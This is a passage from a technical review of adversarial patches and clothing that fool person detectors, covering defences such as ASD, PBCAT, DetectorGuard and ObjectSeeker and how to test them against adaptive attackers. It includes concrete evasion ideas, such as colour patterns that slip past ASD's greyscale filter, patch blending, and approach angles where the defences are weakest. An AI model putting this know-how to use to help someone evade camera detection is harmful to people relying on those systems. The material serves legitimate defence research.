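| Defence | AP in simulation, undefended texture | AP in simulation, ensemble texture | ASR on film, undefended texture | ASR on film, ensemble texture |
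|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.19 | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 62.65 | 11.08 | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| Norm clipping | 7.59 | 3.71 | 95.31% | 98.44% |
| LGS | 0.87 | 1.19 | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 1.72 | 0.76 | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 0.43 | 0.60 | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| APE | 0.05 | 0.36 | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| UDF | 1.51 | 1.65 | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 5.32 | 17.24 | 78.91% | 87.50% |
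| NAPGuard | 0.02 | 0.60 | 96.09% | 96.09% |

The ensemble clothes succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against every defence. Against the undefended detector, they succeeded in 123 of 128 frames, which matches the 96.09% in the paper's table, though the abstract gives 96.06%. When the wearer faced the camera, the success rate exceeded 80% against every defence. It was usually lowest from the side, where less of the pattern is visible.

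The pattern must account for most of this. With a random texture, the undefended detector had an AP of 88.52 in simulation. On film, the adversarially trained detector found the wearer of the "undefended" clothes in about 95% of frames, so the people were clearly visible. But frames of two people in the same outfit look alike, so small differences between defences may not hold for other wearers or places.

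### Most of the defences failed without an adaptive attack

In simulation, the texture made for the undefended detector defeated seven of the nine defences, reducing AP to 5.32 or less. Zhang and colleagues made adaptive textures only for adversarial training and norm clipping. The one for norm clipping was barely necessary, since the original texture had already reduced AP to 7.59.

When printed, the same texture succeeded in only 28.12% of frames against LGS and 25.00% against IDBD, although both defences had an AP below 2 in simulation. The ensemble clothes raised these rates to 82.81% and 69.53%, even though neither defence was part of the ensemble. The adversarially trained detector in the ensemble probably explains the increase for LGS, because clothes optimised on that detector alone succeeded in 78.91% of frames.

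For most of the nine defences, the experiment shows what happens when the attack covers more of the body, but it provides little evidence about attackers who know the defence. An attacker who optimised clothes directly against LGS or IDBD might do even better.

Clothes also undermine defences that find and remove a patch. If a filter correctly finds and blanks the shirt and trousers, the detector has little more than a head and hands to work with. The success rates don't distinguish between a filter that misses the clothes and one that erases the wearer. SAC may have erased the wearer in simulation, since adding it lowered AP from 88.52 to 48.46 even with a harmless random texture.

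On film, the four sets of clothes had exactly the same attack success rates against SAC and NAPGuard as against the undefended detector, at 96.09%, 67.97%, 78.12% and 96.09%. Most likely, neither defence changed the filmed images in a way that affected detection. Both learned to find patches from examples, and patterned fabric may look too different from those examples.

### What Jedi's failure says about universal properties

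In simulation, Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defences against the ensemble texture, at 17.24. On film, the same texture defeated it in 87.50% of frames, and four other defences did better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Jedi's good result in simulation depended on unrealistic rendering. The change of measure may also have contributed to the difference, because AP counts people detected with low confidence, whereas the filmed test ignores every box with a confidence below 0.5.

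The attack did not target Jedi or limit entropy. If every effective pattern had to exceed Jedi's entropy threshold, Jedi should have found this one. Perhaps the filmed pattern stayed below the threshold, in which case attacks this large do not always have high entropy. Or Jedi may have found the pattern but repainted so much of the person that the detector missed them. In that case, attacks this large might still always have high entropy, but detecting it would not stop them. Jedi's masks would show which explanation is right, but Zhang and colleagues report only what the detector found. Jedi and IDBD, the two defences based on entropy, worked better when the wearer was closer. That fits the first explanation, since a distant camera blurs fine detail and so lowers entropy.

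Jedi does work against some printed clothes. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested it on videos of two earlier designs made to attack an undefended Faster R-CNN: AdvTexture, a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT, the camouflage of Hu and colleagues. Jedi raised AP from 0.23 to 80.36 on AdvTexture and from 5.94 to 92.85 on AdvCaT. LGS reached 98.83 on AdvCaT but only 0.44 on AdvTexture. The property a defence uses to detect one design may therefore be missing from another.

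The 2025 clothes experiment is weaker evidence against Zheng and colleagues' other explanations because it did not include PAD, DIFFender, NutNet or Zmask. Norm clipping and Zmask both rely on large activations but handle them differently, so one can fail where the other works.

### When a badly placed box counts as a success

The overlap threshold of 0.5 may make the clothes look more effective than they are. A detector might detect the wearer but draw a box twice as large as it should be, and the frame could then count as a successful attack. Hu and colleagues measured the size of this effect in simulation on Faster R-CNN.

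| Clothing | ASR at an IoU threshold of 0.5 | At 0.1 | At 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | 99.98% | 21.73% | 1.44% |
| AdvCaT | 99.52% | 99.21% | 95.18% |

AdvTexture hardly ever stopped the detector from reporting a person somewhere around the wearer, but mainly made it misplace the box. Zhang and colleagues report no results at lower thresholds, so some of their successes may also be misplaced boxes rather than missed people. A misplaced box would still trigger a burglar alarm, but a robot steering around the person needs an accurate one.

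### Spectral decomposition as a response

In the 2026 paper, Zhang, Chang and colleagues proposed a defence against both patches and clothes called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD). It looks for strong contrasts at several scales, using a wavelet transform that separates an image into fine and coarse detail. ASD converts the image to greyscale and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. If the upper pixels of a block have brightness a and b and the lower ones c and d, the transform computes

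$$D^h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v = \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

The strength of the detail is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the left column of a block has a brightness of 0.60 and the right column 0.40, the strength is 0.20. With 0.58 and 0.42, it is 0.16.

1. ASD repeats the calculation on coarser versions of the image, up to three scales in all.
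2. It averages the strengths over neighbouring blocks and marks those above a threshold, which is 0.17 at the finest scale and doubles at each coarser one.
3. It blurs the marked areas.
4. The detector processes the original image and three copies filtered at one, two and three scales, and ASD merges the boxes from all four.

Merging makes hiding harder, because the detector has to find the person in only one of the four versions. Merging could backfire against an appearing attack, since a false person detected in the unfiltered image would also be kept. The tests on detectors covered only hiding attacks.

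Zhang, Chang and colleagues combined ASD with an adversarially trained detector because they expected attackers to evade the filter with faint patterns. They tried three adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN, using patches on the INRIA photographs.

| Adaptive attack | AP with ASD alone | AP with ASD and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise through the filter and detector | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| Also add the strength of detail to the loss | 71.85 | 88.00 |
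| Keep all pixel values between 0.415 and 0.585 | 58.78 | 92.71 |

For comparison, AP was 36.99 with no defence and 55.46 with adversarial training alone. The third attack is designed to evade the filter. No block inside its patch can have a strength above 0.17, so ASD can respond only to the contrast at the patch's border. The score of 58.78 therefore shows roughly how well a patch works without the property that ASD detects. Such a patch is weaker than an ordinary one but still harmful, since AP on clean images is 96.34. Adversarial training removes most of the remaining effect.

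Adversarial clothes were harder to defend against than patches. In simulated adaptive tests, AP on AdvTexture was 0.21 with no defence, 15.86 with ASD, 29.08 with adversarial training and 70.08 with both. On AdvCaT, using both gave only 54.64. Averaged over two patch attacks and two clothing attacks, the combination scored 68.69, and the next best defence, NAPGuard with adversarial training, scored 46.96. The lead was much smaller on YOLOv8, where the combination scored 57.81 and LGS with adversarial training scored 53.14. ASD is also fast, taking 57 milliseconds per image including detection, compared with 23 for the detector alone.

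In their adaptive attacks, Zhang, Chang and colleagues used a straight-through estimator against SAC and Jedi. They describe none for ASD because, they say, blurring preserves gradients. They are right about blurring, but the threshold that decides where to blur does not preserve gradients. The second attack could compensate for this, but they report only one weight for its added term, and the term keeps penalising detail that is already below the threshold.

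The argument for combining the two defences also has a logical gap. The paper proves that small changes to pixels produce little detail, but this doesn't imply its conclusion that a pattern with little detail must be a small change. A plain coat has no internal detail, even if its colour is very different from what was there before.

Colour is a more promising way round the filter. In a common greyscale conversion, red counts for about 30% of brightness and green for 59%, so full red looks the same as green at about half strength. A red and green chequerboard in these shades would have almost no detail in greyscale, but the detector would receive a strong colour pattern. The third attack rules out such patterns because it limits every colour channel. An attacker could limit only the brightness, and testing this would show whether adversarial training protects against patches that ASD misses.

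The filmed test adds little because its clothes were not designed against ASD. Adversarial training alone scored 99.01 on AdvTexture and 100 on AdvCaT, and adding ASD raised the first score to 100. Zhang, Chang and colleagues did not test the ensemble clothes from 2025, which would have been harder to defend against, since they had beaten an adversarially trained detector in 64.84% of frames. The adversarially trained detectors in both studies had been trained on images with faint changes throughout, whereas Li (2025), in *PBCAT*, added small patches to the training.

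## Adversarial training and certified defences

Most of the defences described so far filter the detector's input and leave the detector unchanged. Adversarial training and certified defences instead account for adaptive attacks in their design. Adversarial training exposes the detector to attacks while it learns. A certified defence comes with a proof that holds for every patch of a stated kind.

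### Training against the worst patch

Adversarial training looks for detector weights θ that keep the error low even under the most damaging patch:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta(x + M\odot\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image with true boxes y, M is 1 inside the patch area and 0 elsewhere, and ε limits how far any pixel may change. The attacker solves the inner problem and the defender solves the outer one. SAC's self adversarial training has the same form but makes the segmenter more robust, whereas this training teaches the detector to work with the patch in view.

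Training only approximates the inner maximum by running a short attack and using whatever patch it finds. If that patch produces a loss of 2 and the worst possible patch would produce a loss of 5, the detector learns from the weaker patch and may remain vulnerable to the stronger one.

The position of the patch also matters. Earlier methods for classifiers searched each training image for the most harmful position, which would take far too long for images with many objects. Li's method, PBCAT, uses gradients to avoid this search.

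1. For each labelled object, PBCAT decides with a probability of one half whether to add a patch. It places the patch at random, usually near the middle of the object's box. A fixed position would let the detector infer the box from the patch.
2. One backward pass through the detector gives the gradient at every pixel of the patch.
3. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 with the largest average gradient.
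4. It changes pixels in these squares by up to 64/255 of the brightness range, and pixels anywhere in the image by up to 4/255, in the direction that raises the detector's error.
5. The same backward pass also supplies the gradient for the detector's weights, so training costs about as much as usual.

Each side of the patch is about 0.28 times the box's diagonal. For a person's box of 80 by 183 pixels, the patch measures about 56 by 56 pixels and each small square 7 by 7. The 32 selected squares cover about 11% of the box.

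### PBCAT's results under adaptive attack

Li trained Faster R-CNN on COCO and attacked the trained model directly. Nothing in the model blocks gradients, so the attack didn't need backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The other defences in the comparison also faced white-box adaptive attacks. AdvOD, an earlier form of adversarial training, trains only on faint noise across the whole image. The table shows average precision (AP) for "person" against the patch of Thys and colleagues on INRIA photographs and against the two clothing designs in simulation.

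| Defence | No attack (INRIA) | Patch | AdvTexture clothes | AdvCaT clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Norm clipping | 96.8 | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT has the highest score under every attack and loses less than a point on clean photographs. It uses no large auxiliary model, no randomness at test time and no rule about what patches look like, so none of the benchmark's three explanations for robustness applies to it.

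Jedi's scores are also relevant to the claim about universal properties. Jedi had worked well in filmed tests against AdvTexture clothes made for an undefended detector, but its AP was only 2.3 against simulated clothes optimised with Jedi in place. Although film and simulation differ, an attacker who takes Jedi into account can apparently find clothing patterns that defeat it.

In Li's other experiments, training on patches did not always help. With plain square patches and no added noise, AP under the patch attack was 35.4, slightly below the undefended score. Adding faint noise across the image raised it to 72.8, and selecting the small squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. When PBCAT chose the squares at random, AP was only 59.0. In a version with 16 squares, doubling the training patch's edge length lowered AP from 78.3 to 63.4 under the patch attack and from 50.8 to 24.6 on AdvTexture.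 Li suspects that such large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

The benefit of PBCAT varies between detectors. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, it raised AP under the patch attack from 2.4 to 56.3. On FCOS, which finds objects in a single pass, it raised AP only from 53.9 to 58.0, although it added 55 points against AdvTexture.

The attacks kept their original settings, which were chosen for ordinary detectors. Fooling a hardened detector may take a longer attack, several starting points or a different loss, so the 77.6 figure could still fall. Li also ran the trained detector on four existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, and it detected the people in most frames. Those clothes were not made to fool PBCAT. A harder test would film clothes optimised against PBCAT itself, since clothes designed partly against an adversarially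 trained detector fooled it in the 2025 experiment.

### Patches and detectors optimised in turn

PBCAT updates the attack and the detector together at every training step. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) alternates between them more slowly. It optimises a patch against an ordinary YOLOv10 detector, retrains the detector on images containing that patch, then optimises a new patch against the retrained detector, and repeats this for several rounds. A patch from the first round is called first-order, as is the detector trained on it.

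They compared four versions of this procedure, producing either one or three training patches per round and training the detector either on the latest patches alone or on all patches so far. For testing, they optimised four further patches per round, which they did not use to train any detector.

Bayer and colleagues measured AP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower values than AP at 0.5 alone. On a scale from 0 to 100, the original detector scored 59 on clean images and 52 with plain grey squares in place of patches. Covering people therefore lowered the score by 7 points without any adversarial pattern.

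In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and no earlier ones, adversarial patches lowered AP by a further 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The largest loss was 16 points, which left an AP of about 36. Each person in the test images had a 50% chance of carrying a patch, so the loss was probably larger among those who did.

Every retrained detector resisted first-order patches better than the original did. Patches from later rounds did much more damage on average than first-order ones, and later detectors tended to be harder to fool. But retraining only partly restored performance against the later patches. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently.

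Detectors trained only on the latest patches also lost some of their resistance to earlier ones. With three new patches per round, a second-order detector resisted first-order patches less well than a first-order detector did, and the same happened in later rounds. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set solved this.

Bayer and colleagues tested the patches on 21 other YOLO detectors, none of which had been hardened. In the versions that kept earlier patches, new patches tended to become more effective over the rounds, though unevenly. In the other versions, second-order patches were more effective than first-order ones, but patches generally weakened over the rounds. A patch optimised against an unusual, heavily retrained detector may exploit weaknesses that ordinary detectors lack.

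Optimising one patch took about 3.5 hours, which limited the number of rounds of attack and retraining, and Bayer and colleagues could not tell whether more rounds would eventually lead to a stable result. They also trained their detectors on a few fixed patches, whereas PBCAT computes new ones throughout training. The results are therefore better evidence about retraining on known patches than about adversarial training in general.

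### DetectorGuard: a detection or an alert

A detector that withstands many attacks may still fail against the next one. A certified defence addresses this by bounding the effect of any allowed patch, without having to find the worst one.

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, paired an ordinary detector with a second network that estimates only where objects are. Each feature in this network depends on a window of 33 by 33 pixels, so a patch cannot influence features far away from it. Along each side of the image, a patch of width p can affect at most

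$$\Big\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \Big\rceil$$

features, where r is the window width and s the distance between neighbouring windows. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, that is 8 features per side. The patch can therefore corrupt at most 64 of the 2,304 features that the network computes for an image of 416 by 416 pixels.

The network adds up the evidence for an object from many features and sets any negative evidence to zero. The most an attacker can do to hide an object is therefore to reduce the evidence from the corrupted features to zero. In a simplified example, ten features each contribute 5 units of evidence for a dog, and the threshold is 32. If the patch can reach three features, at least 35 units remain and the network still reports an object. If it can reach four, only 30 units are guaranteed, so the proof fails.

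DetectorGuard then compares this map of objects with the boxes from the ordinary detector. If the map shows a cluster of strong evidence that no box covers, it raises an alert and returns no detections. If the detector reports a box where the map shows nothing, DetectorGuard accepts the detector's output. This rule keeps AP on clean images within a point of the undefended detector's, even though the second network misses many objects.

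Xiang and Mittal guarantee that, for a certified object, their system either reports a box covering at least part of the object or raises an alert. They do not guarantee that the object's class is correct. In their main tests, the guarantee holds for one patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, with any content and at any position in a specified set. An attacker can still disable the system by triggering alerts. This may be acceptable for a car with a driver ready to take over, but less so for an unattended camera.

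With YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, the guarantee held for 24.6% of objects in Pascal VOC when the patch was far from the object, 18.6% when it was close and 7.5% when it was on top of the object. On COCO, the figures were 10.1%, 6.5% and 1.9%. The COCO figures are lower partly because more than 44% of its objects are smaller than the patch. False alerts occurred on 4.0% of clean VOC images and 1.6% of clean COCO images.

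### ObjectSeeker and the copy without a patch

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for alerts. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, each with a different side of the line blacked out. An ordinary detector then processes all 120 copies and the original image.

To see why this works, suppose an image is 100 pixels wide and has vertical lines at columns 25, 50 and 75. A person occupies columns 30 to 70, and a patch occupies columns 55 to 65.

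| Line | Copy that keeps the left side | Copy that keeps the right side |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | No patch, no person | Patch and whole person |
| 50 | No patch, left half of the person | Patch and right half of the person |
| 75 | Patch and whole person | No patch, no person |

The copy that keeps columns 0 to 50 contains half of the person and none of the patch, so the attacker cannot change this copy or the detector's output for it by changing the patch. If the detector finds the person there, no choice of patch pixels can remove that box. If a copy contains any part of the patch, the attacker can influence the output, so a detection there provides no such guarantee.

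A patch-free copy helps only if it shows enough of the object. If the person occupied only columns 40 to 60 and the patch covered columns 45 to 55, the patch-free copies made with these vertical lines would show none of the person. Horizontal lines might still help, for example by removing a patch on the chest but keeping the legs. More lines also help because they allow cuts closer to the patch.

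ObjectSeeker's lines do not depend on the patch's size or shape, so its user doesn't need to know them, whereas SAC's shape completion requires the patch's true size to be on its list of candidate sizes.

Two patches can defeat the simple version. If they occupy columns 10 to 20 and 80 to 90, every copy made with the vertical lines above contains at least one patch. Xiang and colleagues suggest combining masks in pairs to cover two patches, but this raises the number of copies from 120 to as many as 7,260.

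### How a safe box survives the merging step

The detector may find the same person in dozens of masked copies of the image, so ObjectSeeker has to merge duplicate boxes. It discards a box from a masked copy if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the original image. The attacker controls what the detector reports on the original image and could try to use a false box there to eliminate the correct box from a masked copy.

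The proof limits what this can achieve. If b is the box from the patch-free copy, g the object's true box and τ the 60% threshold, the final output always contains a box of the right class that covers more than

$$\frac{\tau\,|b| - |b\setminus g|}{|g|}$$

of the true box, provided this value is above zero. The vertical bars denote area, and b∖g is the part of b outside g. Suppose the true box has an area of 1,000 and the safe box an area of 500, all of it inside the true box. The guaranteed share is then 0.6 × 500 / 1,000, or 30%. To eliminate the safe box, a false box must cover more than 60% of it, and in doing so it covers more than 30% of the person. If 300 of the 500 units lay outside the true box, the guaranteed share would be zero and the object would not be certified.

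To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues check this condition for every permitted patch position. Their main results require only that the final box cover some part of the object, however small. The table shows the percentage of objects certified against a single square patch covering 1% of the image. All the figures are for the YOLOR detector, set to find 80% of VOC objects or 60% of COCO objects on clean images.

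| Position of the patch | VOC, ObjectSeeker | VOC, DetectorGuard | COCO, ObjectSeeker | COCO, DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9 | 32.7 | 41.5 | 13.7 |
| Close to the object | 46.7 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 8.0 |
| On the object | 18.0 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 3.0 |

ObjectSeeker certifies more objects even though its guarantee is stronger. The guarantee includes the correct class and does not allow an alert to replace a detection. Patches on the object are the hardest case, so 18.0% and 15.5% are also the shares of objects certified against a patch placed anywhere. These figures are the relevant ones for a patch that someone wears or carries. They fell further as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, while the shares for distant and nearby patches barely changed.

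ObjectSeeker lowered AP on clean images by about 1 point. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, because the detector has to run 121 times per image. Xiang and colleagues report that eight graphics processors and other optimisations reduce the delay to 40 milliseconds on VOC.

Both guarantees apply only to hiding attacks. ObjectSeeker may even make appearing attacks easier, because a false object detected in just one masked copy can reach the final output.

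### Why a measured score and a certificate are not comparable

Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark included a separate test of both certified defences against patches from the T-SEA attack. The table shows AP for "person" on YOLOv3.

| Defence | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 |

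NutNet and PAD clearly did better against these patches, as Zheng and colleagues point out. But these patches were not adaptive, whereas a certificate covers all patches within its threat model, including those that nobody has yet thought of. If the same rule decides what counts as a detection, then

$$\text{certified recall} \;\le\; \text{recall under the worst allowed patch} \;\le\; \text{recall under a tested patch}$$

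Certification gives a lower limit on how many people a defence finds against the worst allowed patch, and an attack gives an upper limit. Suppose an uncertified defence finds 87 of 100 people under one attack, while a certified defence finds 69 and has certificates for 18. Against the worst allowed patch, the uncertified defence finds between 0 and 87 people, and the certified one between 18 and 69. The ranges overlap, so either defence could be better. A stronger attack would lower the upper limits, and a better proof would raise the certified defence's lower limit.

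AP also doesn't measure what the certificates guarantee. A box around the visible third of a person satisfies ObjectSeeker's guarantee, but its IoU with the true box is about 0.33, so it counts as a miss when AP is computed at a threshold of 0.5. An alert satisfies DetectorGuard's guarantee, but AP has no natural way to credit it.

The guarantees apply only to a single patch of a tested size. The two-patch scores in the table are therefore empirical results without a guarantee, and the certificates don't cover adversarial clothes. Certification also requires the object's true box, which is unknown in deployment. An operator can know that the guarantee held for 18% of objects in a test set, but not whether it holds for the person in front of the camera.

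### Certified defences since 2022

The two certified detector defences in the benchmark date from 2021 and 2022, and more recent work on certified patch defences has concentrated on classifiers. Xiang and Mittal explain that extending these defences to detectors is hard because a guarantee for one label does not cover a list of boxes, and a classifier's errors on clean images multiply when it is applied to many regions.

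*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, 2025) comes closest to object detection. It defends classifiers that list all the objects in an image without locating them, by treating each possible object as a separate yes-or-no question and applying an existing certified defence, PatchCleanser, to each. A guarantee that "person" stays on the list would be enough for some alarms, but a self-driving car also needs the person's location.

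*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) chooses masks for ordinary classifiers so that they cover every possible patch position at least a set number of times. This raised certified accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over PatchCleanser. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees a warning whenever a patch changes the prediction for a certified image. Unlike earlier methods, it can also certify some images that the classifier gets wrong even without a patch. *MRCert* (2026) is designed to certify images that already contain a patch when they reach the deployed system, which is closer to what a camera operator needs than a certificate computed in advance on clean test images.

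## How to test a defence against an adaptive attacker

Without a certificate, the evidence for a defence is that attacks on it failed, which means little if the attacks were weak. In 2018 and 2020, researchers re-tested published defences and found that most of the original attacks had been too weak. Those defences were meant to protect image classifiers against small changes spread over the whole image, but evaluators of patch defences can make the same mistakes.

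### The 2018 and 2020 re-evaluations

Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. They could not push the other two, which both used adversarial training, below the accuracy their designers had claimed.

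Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen later defences to represent a range of ideas and reduced the accuracy of every one far below what was claimed, though not always to zero. Nearly all designers were testing adaptive attacks by 2020, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Their attacks were still inadequate, and Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to improve on them.

The table shows accuracy under attack for five of the defences from the two studies.

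| Defence | Designers' attack | Re-evaluation | Weakness of the designers' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Used a small, fixed set of random draws |
| PixelDefend, which repairs images with a generative model | 46% | 9% | Did not go through the generative model, because of cost and vanishing gradients |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns pixel values into strings of ones and zeros, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Searched the encoded values with a weaker method than backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) |
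| ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% | Used one random draw per step |
| A separate adversarially trained detector for each class | 30% | 11% | Spent effort on fooling detectors that did not affect the outcome |

Adversarial training alone gave an accuracy of nearly 50%, and adding thermometer encoding lowered it. An adversarially trained ME-Net scored 32%, compared with over 40% for adversarial training alone. In both cases the designers had trained the model on attacks too weak to prepare it for better ones. Anyone who combines a patch filter with adversarial training therefore also needs to test the adversarially trained detector without the filter.

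Designers often tested a defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it to the new defence. Others made the attack too complicated. One group combined four loss terms to evade a defence that makes two checks on each image. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a strong adversarial image, blended it with the original in varying proportions, and searched for a blend that passed both checks. This reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

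They also found a fault in that group's code by following up an odd result. Attacks using two standard losses usually have success rates within a few percentage points of each other, but in the designers' tests one succeeded on 8.5% of images and the other on over 32%. The code omitted the usual step of taking the sign of the gradient, so some updates were far too small.

Automated tools do not remove the need to design an attack for each defence. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. The procedure below is therefore only the minimum that a test should include.

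### State what the attacker may do

Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model precise enough that an experiment could disprove the defence's claim. For a patch defence, the claim might be: "AP on the INRIA test photographs stays above 70 when each person carries one square patch covering at most 10% of their bounding box. The attacker knows everything about the defence except the random numbers used for each image, and must use the same patch on every photograph."

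A claim about a defence should state the shape and number of patches tested, because both affect the result. Zheng and colleagues found that defences vary widely in how well they handle irregular shapes, partly because some locate patches with rectangles. When they raised the number of patches from one to three on the YOLOv3 detector, AP fell from 71.08 to 63.84 with Adyolo, from 87.37 to 83.10 with NAPGuard, and from 32.20 to 27.14 with no defence.

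An attack that exceeds these limits does not disprove the claim. For example, adversarial clothes cannot refute a claim about patches that cover 10% of a person's bounding box. They can still show a camera operator that the defence is of limited use, and Carlini and colleagues regard demonstrating this as valuable research in its own right.

### Attack the whole system

The evaluator first needs a patch that works on the undefended detector, since a patch that fails there cannot be used to test the defence. The evaluator then runs plain gradient descent through the complete system: the patch filter, its thresholds, the replacement of masked pixels and the detector. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with a simple attack like this because it is easier to find out why it failed.

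When a component lacks a useful derivative, the evaluator should try several substitutes. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA, which relies on such a substitute, works only on functions that are already almost differentiable. The identity substitute assumes that the component returns an image close to the original, and they found that ME-Net's reconstruction did not. A patch filter that blacks out the patch violates this assumption even more clearly.

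The evaluator can check a substitute by making a small change to the patch that should lower the filter's score, then measuring the real filter's score before the threshold is applied. If the real score falls in only about half of the trials, over many trials, the substitute is no better than guessing. If it falls in 90% of them, the substitute's gradient is useful even though it is not exact.

At least one attack should need no gradients. PatchBandit, the query-based attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, is one candidate, but it enlarges the patch when progress stalls, so an evaluator would have to cap the patch at the size limit in the threat model. Otherwise the attack might succeed because the patch is larger, and its success would not show whether the white-box attack had useful gradients.

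The blending trick is a cheaper option. Let p be a patch that fools the undefended detector but that the filter catches, and q a plain grey square:

$$p_\alpha = \alpha\,p + (1-\alpha)\,q$$

At α = 1 the filter removes the patch. At α = 0 the filter may ignore the patch, but it no longer fools the detector. Some value in between might get past the filter and still fool the detector. Testing 20 values of α on 100 images takes 2,000 runs of the defence. Even for PAD, which takes 30 seconds per image, that is about 17 hours. If no blend works, a better attack may still exist, because this search covers only blends of two patches.

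Athalye and colleagues recommend that an evaluator who has run several attacks combine the results by taking the most successful attack for each image. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 60, their separate success rates are 40% and 30%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60%. This method applies only to image-specific patches. The wearer of a printed patch has to choose one design in advance, so for universal patches the evaluator should choose the best patch on one set of images and report its results on another.

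### Raise the number of draws and steps until the result settles

Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the ME-Net designers' result of 35% with one random draw per step, then reached 15% by averaging the gradient over 40 draws. For a randomised patch defence, the evaluator should keep increasing both the number of draws used for expectation over transformation (EOT) and the number of steps until AP stops falling. If AP is 70 with one draw, 58 with ten, 52 with 40 and 52 with 160, more draws are unlikely to help this attack, though a different loss might still lower AP.

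The attack should also use new random draws at each step. The resizing defence's designers tested it with an attack over a small, fixed set of random patterns, and Athalye and colleagues found that the resulting images worked on those patterns but not on others. An attack over many more patterns, which the designers had dismissed as computationally impossible, reduced accuracy to zero.

Restarting the attack from different patches guards against a poor starting point. Tramèr and colleagues used this check to decide when to stop attacking the defence that uses one detector per class. Going from 100 to 200 steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. The defence was also simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, so they judged a much stronger attack unlikely.

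Evaluators should test a finished patch several times against a randomised defence and report how many runs had to succeed for the attack to count. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on the resizing defence only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. Accuracy was 0% even under this rule, which favours the defender.

### Tune the balance between fooling and evading

When the attack combines the detector's confidence C with the filter's patch score S, the weight μ between them can determine whether the attack succeeds. An evaluator could try weights from 0.01 to 100 in factors of ten, then search more finely around the best one. The range should also include μ = 0, which gives the ordinary attack. Otherwise the defence can appear stronger against an adaptive attacker than against an ordinary one, as it did in NutNet's original test.

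For the defence with one detector per class, Tramèr and colleagues used a loss that stopped working on the first goal once the attack had reached it with a small margin. If the detector and the filter both have thresholds of 0.5, a similar loss for patches is

$$L(\delta) = \max(0,\; C - 0.5 + \kappa) + \mu\,\max(0,\; S - 0.5 + \kappa)$$

where κ is the margin. Whenever the loss reaches zero, both scores are below their thresholds and the attack has succeeded.

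This loss covers only patches that evade the filter. To find patches that make the filter mask the person, the evaluator also has to minimise the detector's confidence after filtering, without the penalty on S.

### Enlarge the patch and print it

Zheng and colleagues found that defences locate larger patches more accurately but protect the detection of people less well against them. Measuring how well a defence finds patches therefore can't replace measuring AP at several patch sizes.

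A defence needs tests against printed patches under varied conditions. In Zheng and colleagues' photographs, AP rose from about 60 to 85 as the distance grew to 9 metres. The defences did worst when the person stood within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. An average over all angles from −90 to 90 degrees hides this weakness, and an attacker who can choose how to approach the camera can exploit it. Zheng and colleagues used ordinary patches, but a full test would print patches that the evaluator had optimised against the defence.

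### Report more than the drop

A statement such as "AP fell from 76 to 61 under adaptive attack" gives the drop and the final score, but a reader also needs to know:

- AP on clean images with and without the defence, which shows what the defence costs when nobody is attacking.
- AP of the undefended detector under the same adaptive patch, which shows whether evading the defence weakened the patch.
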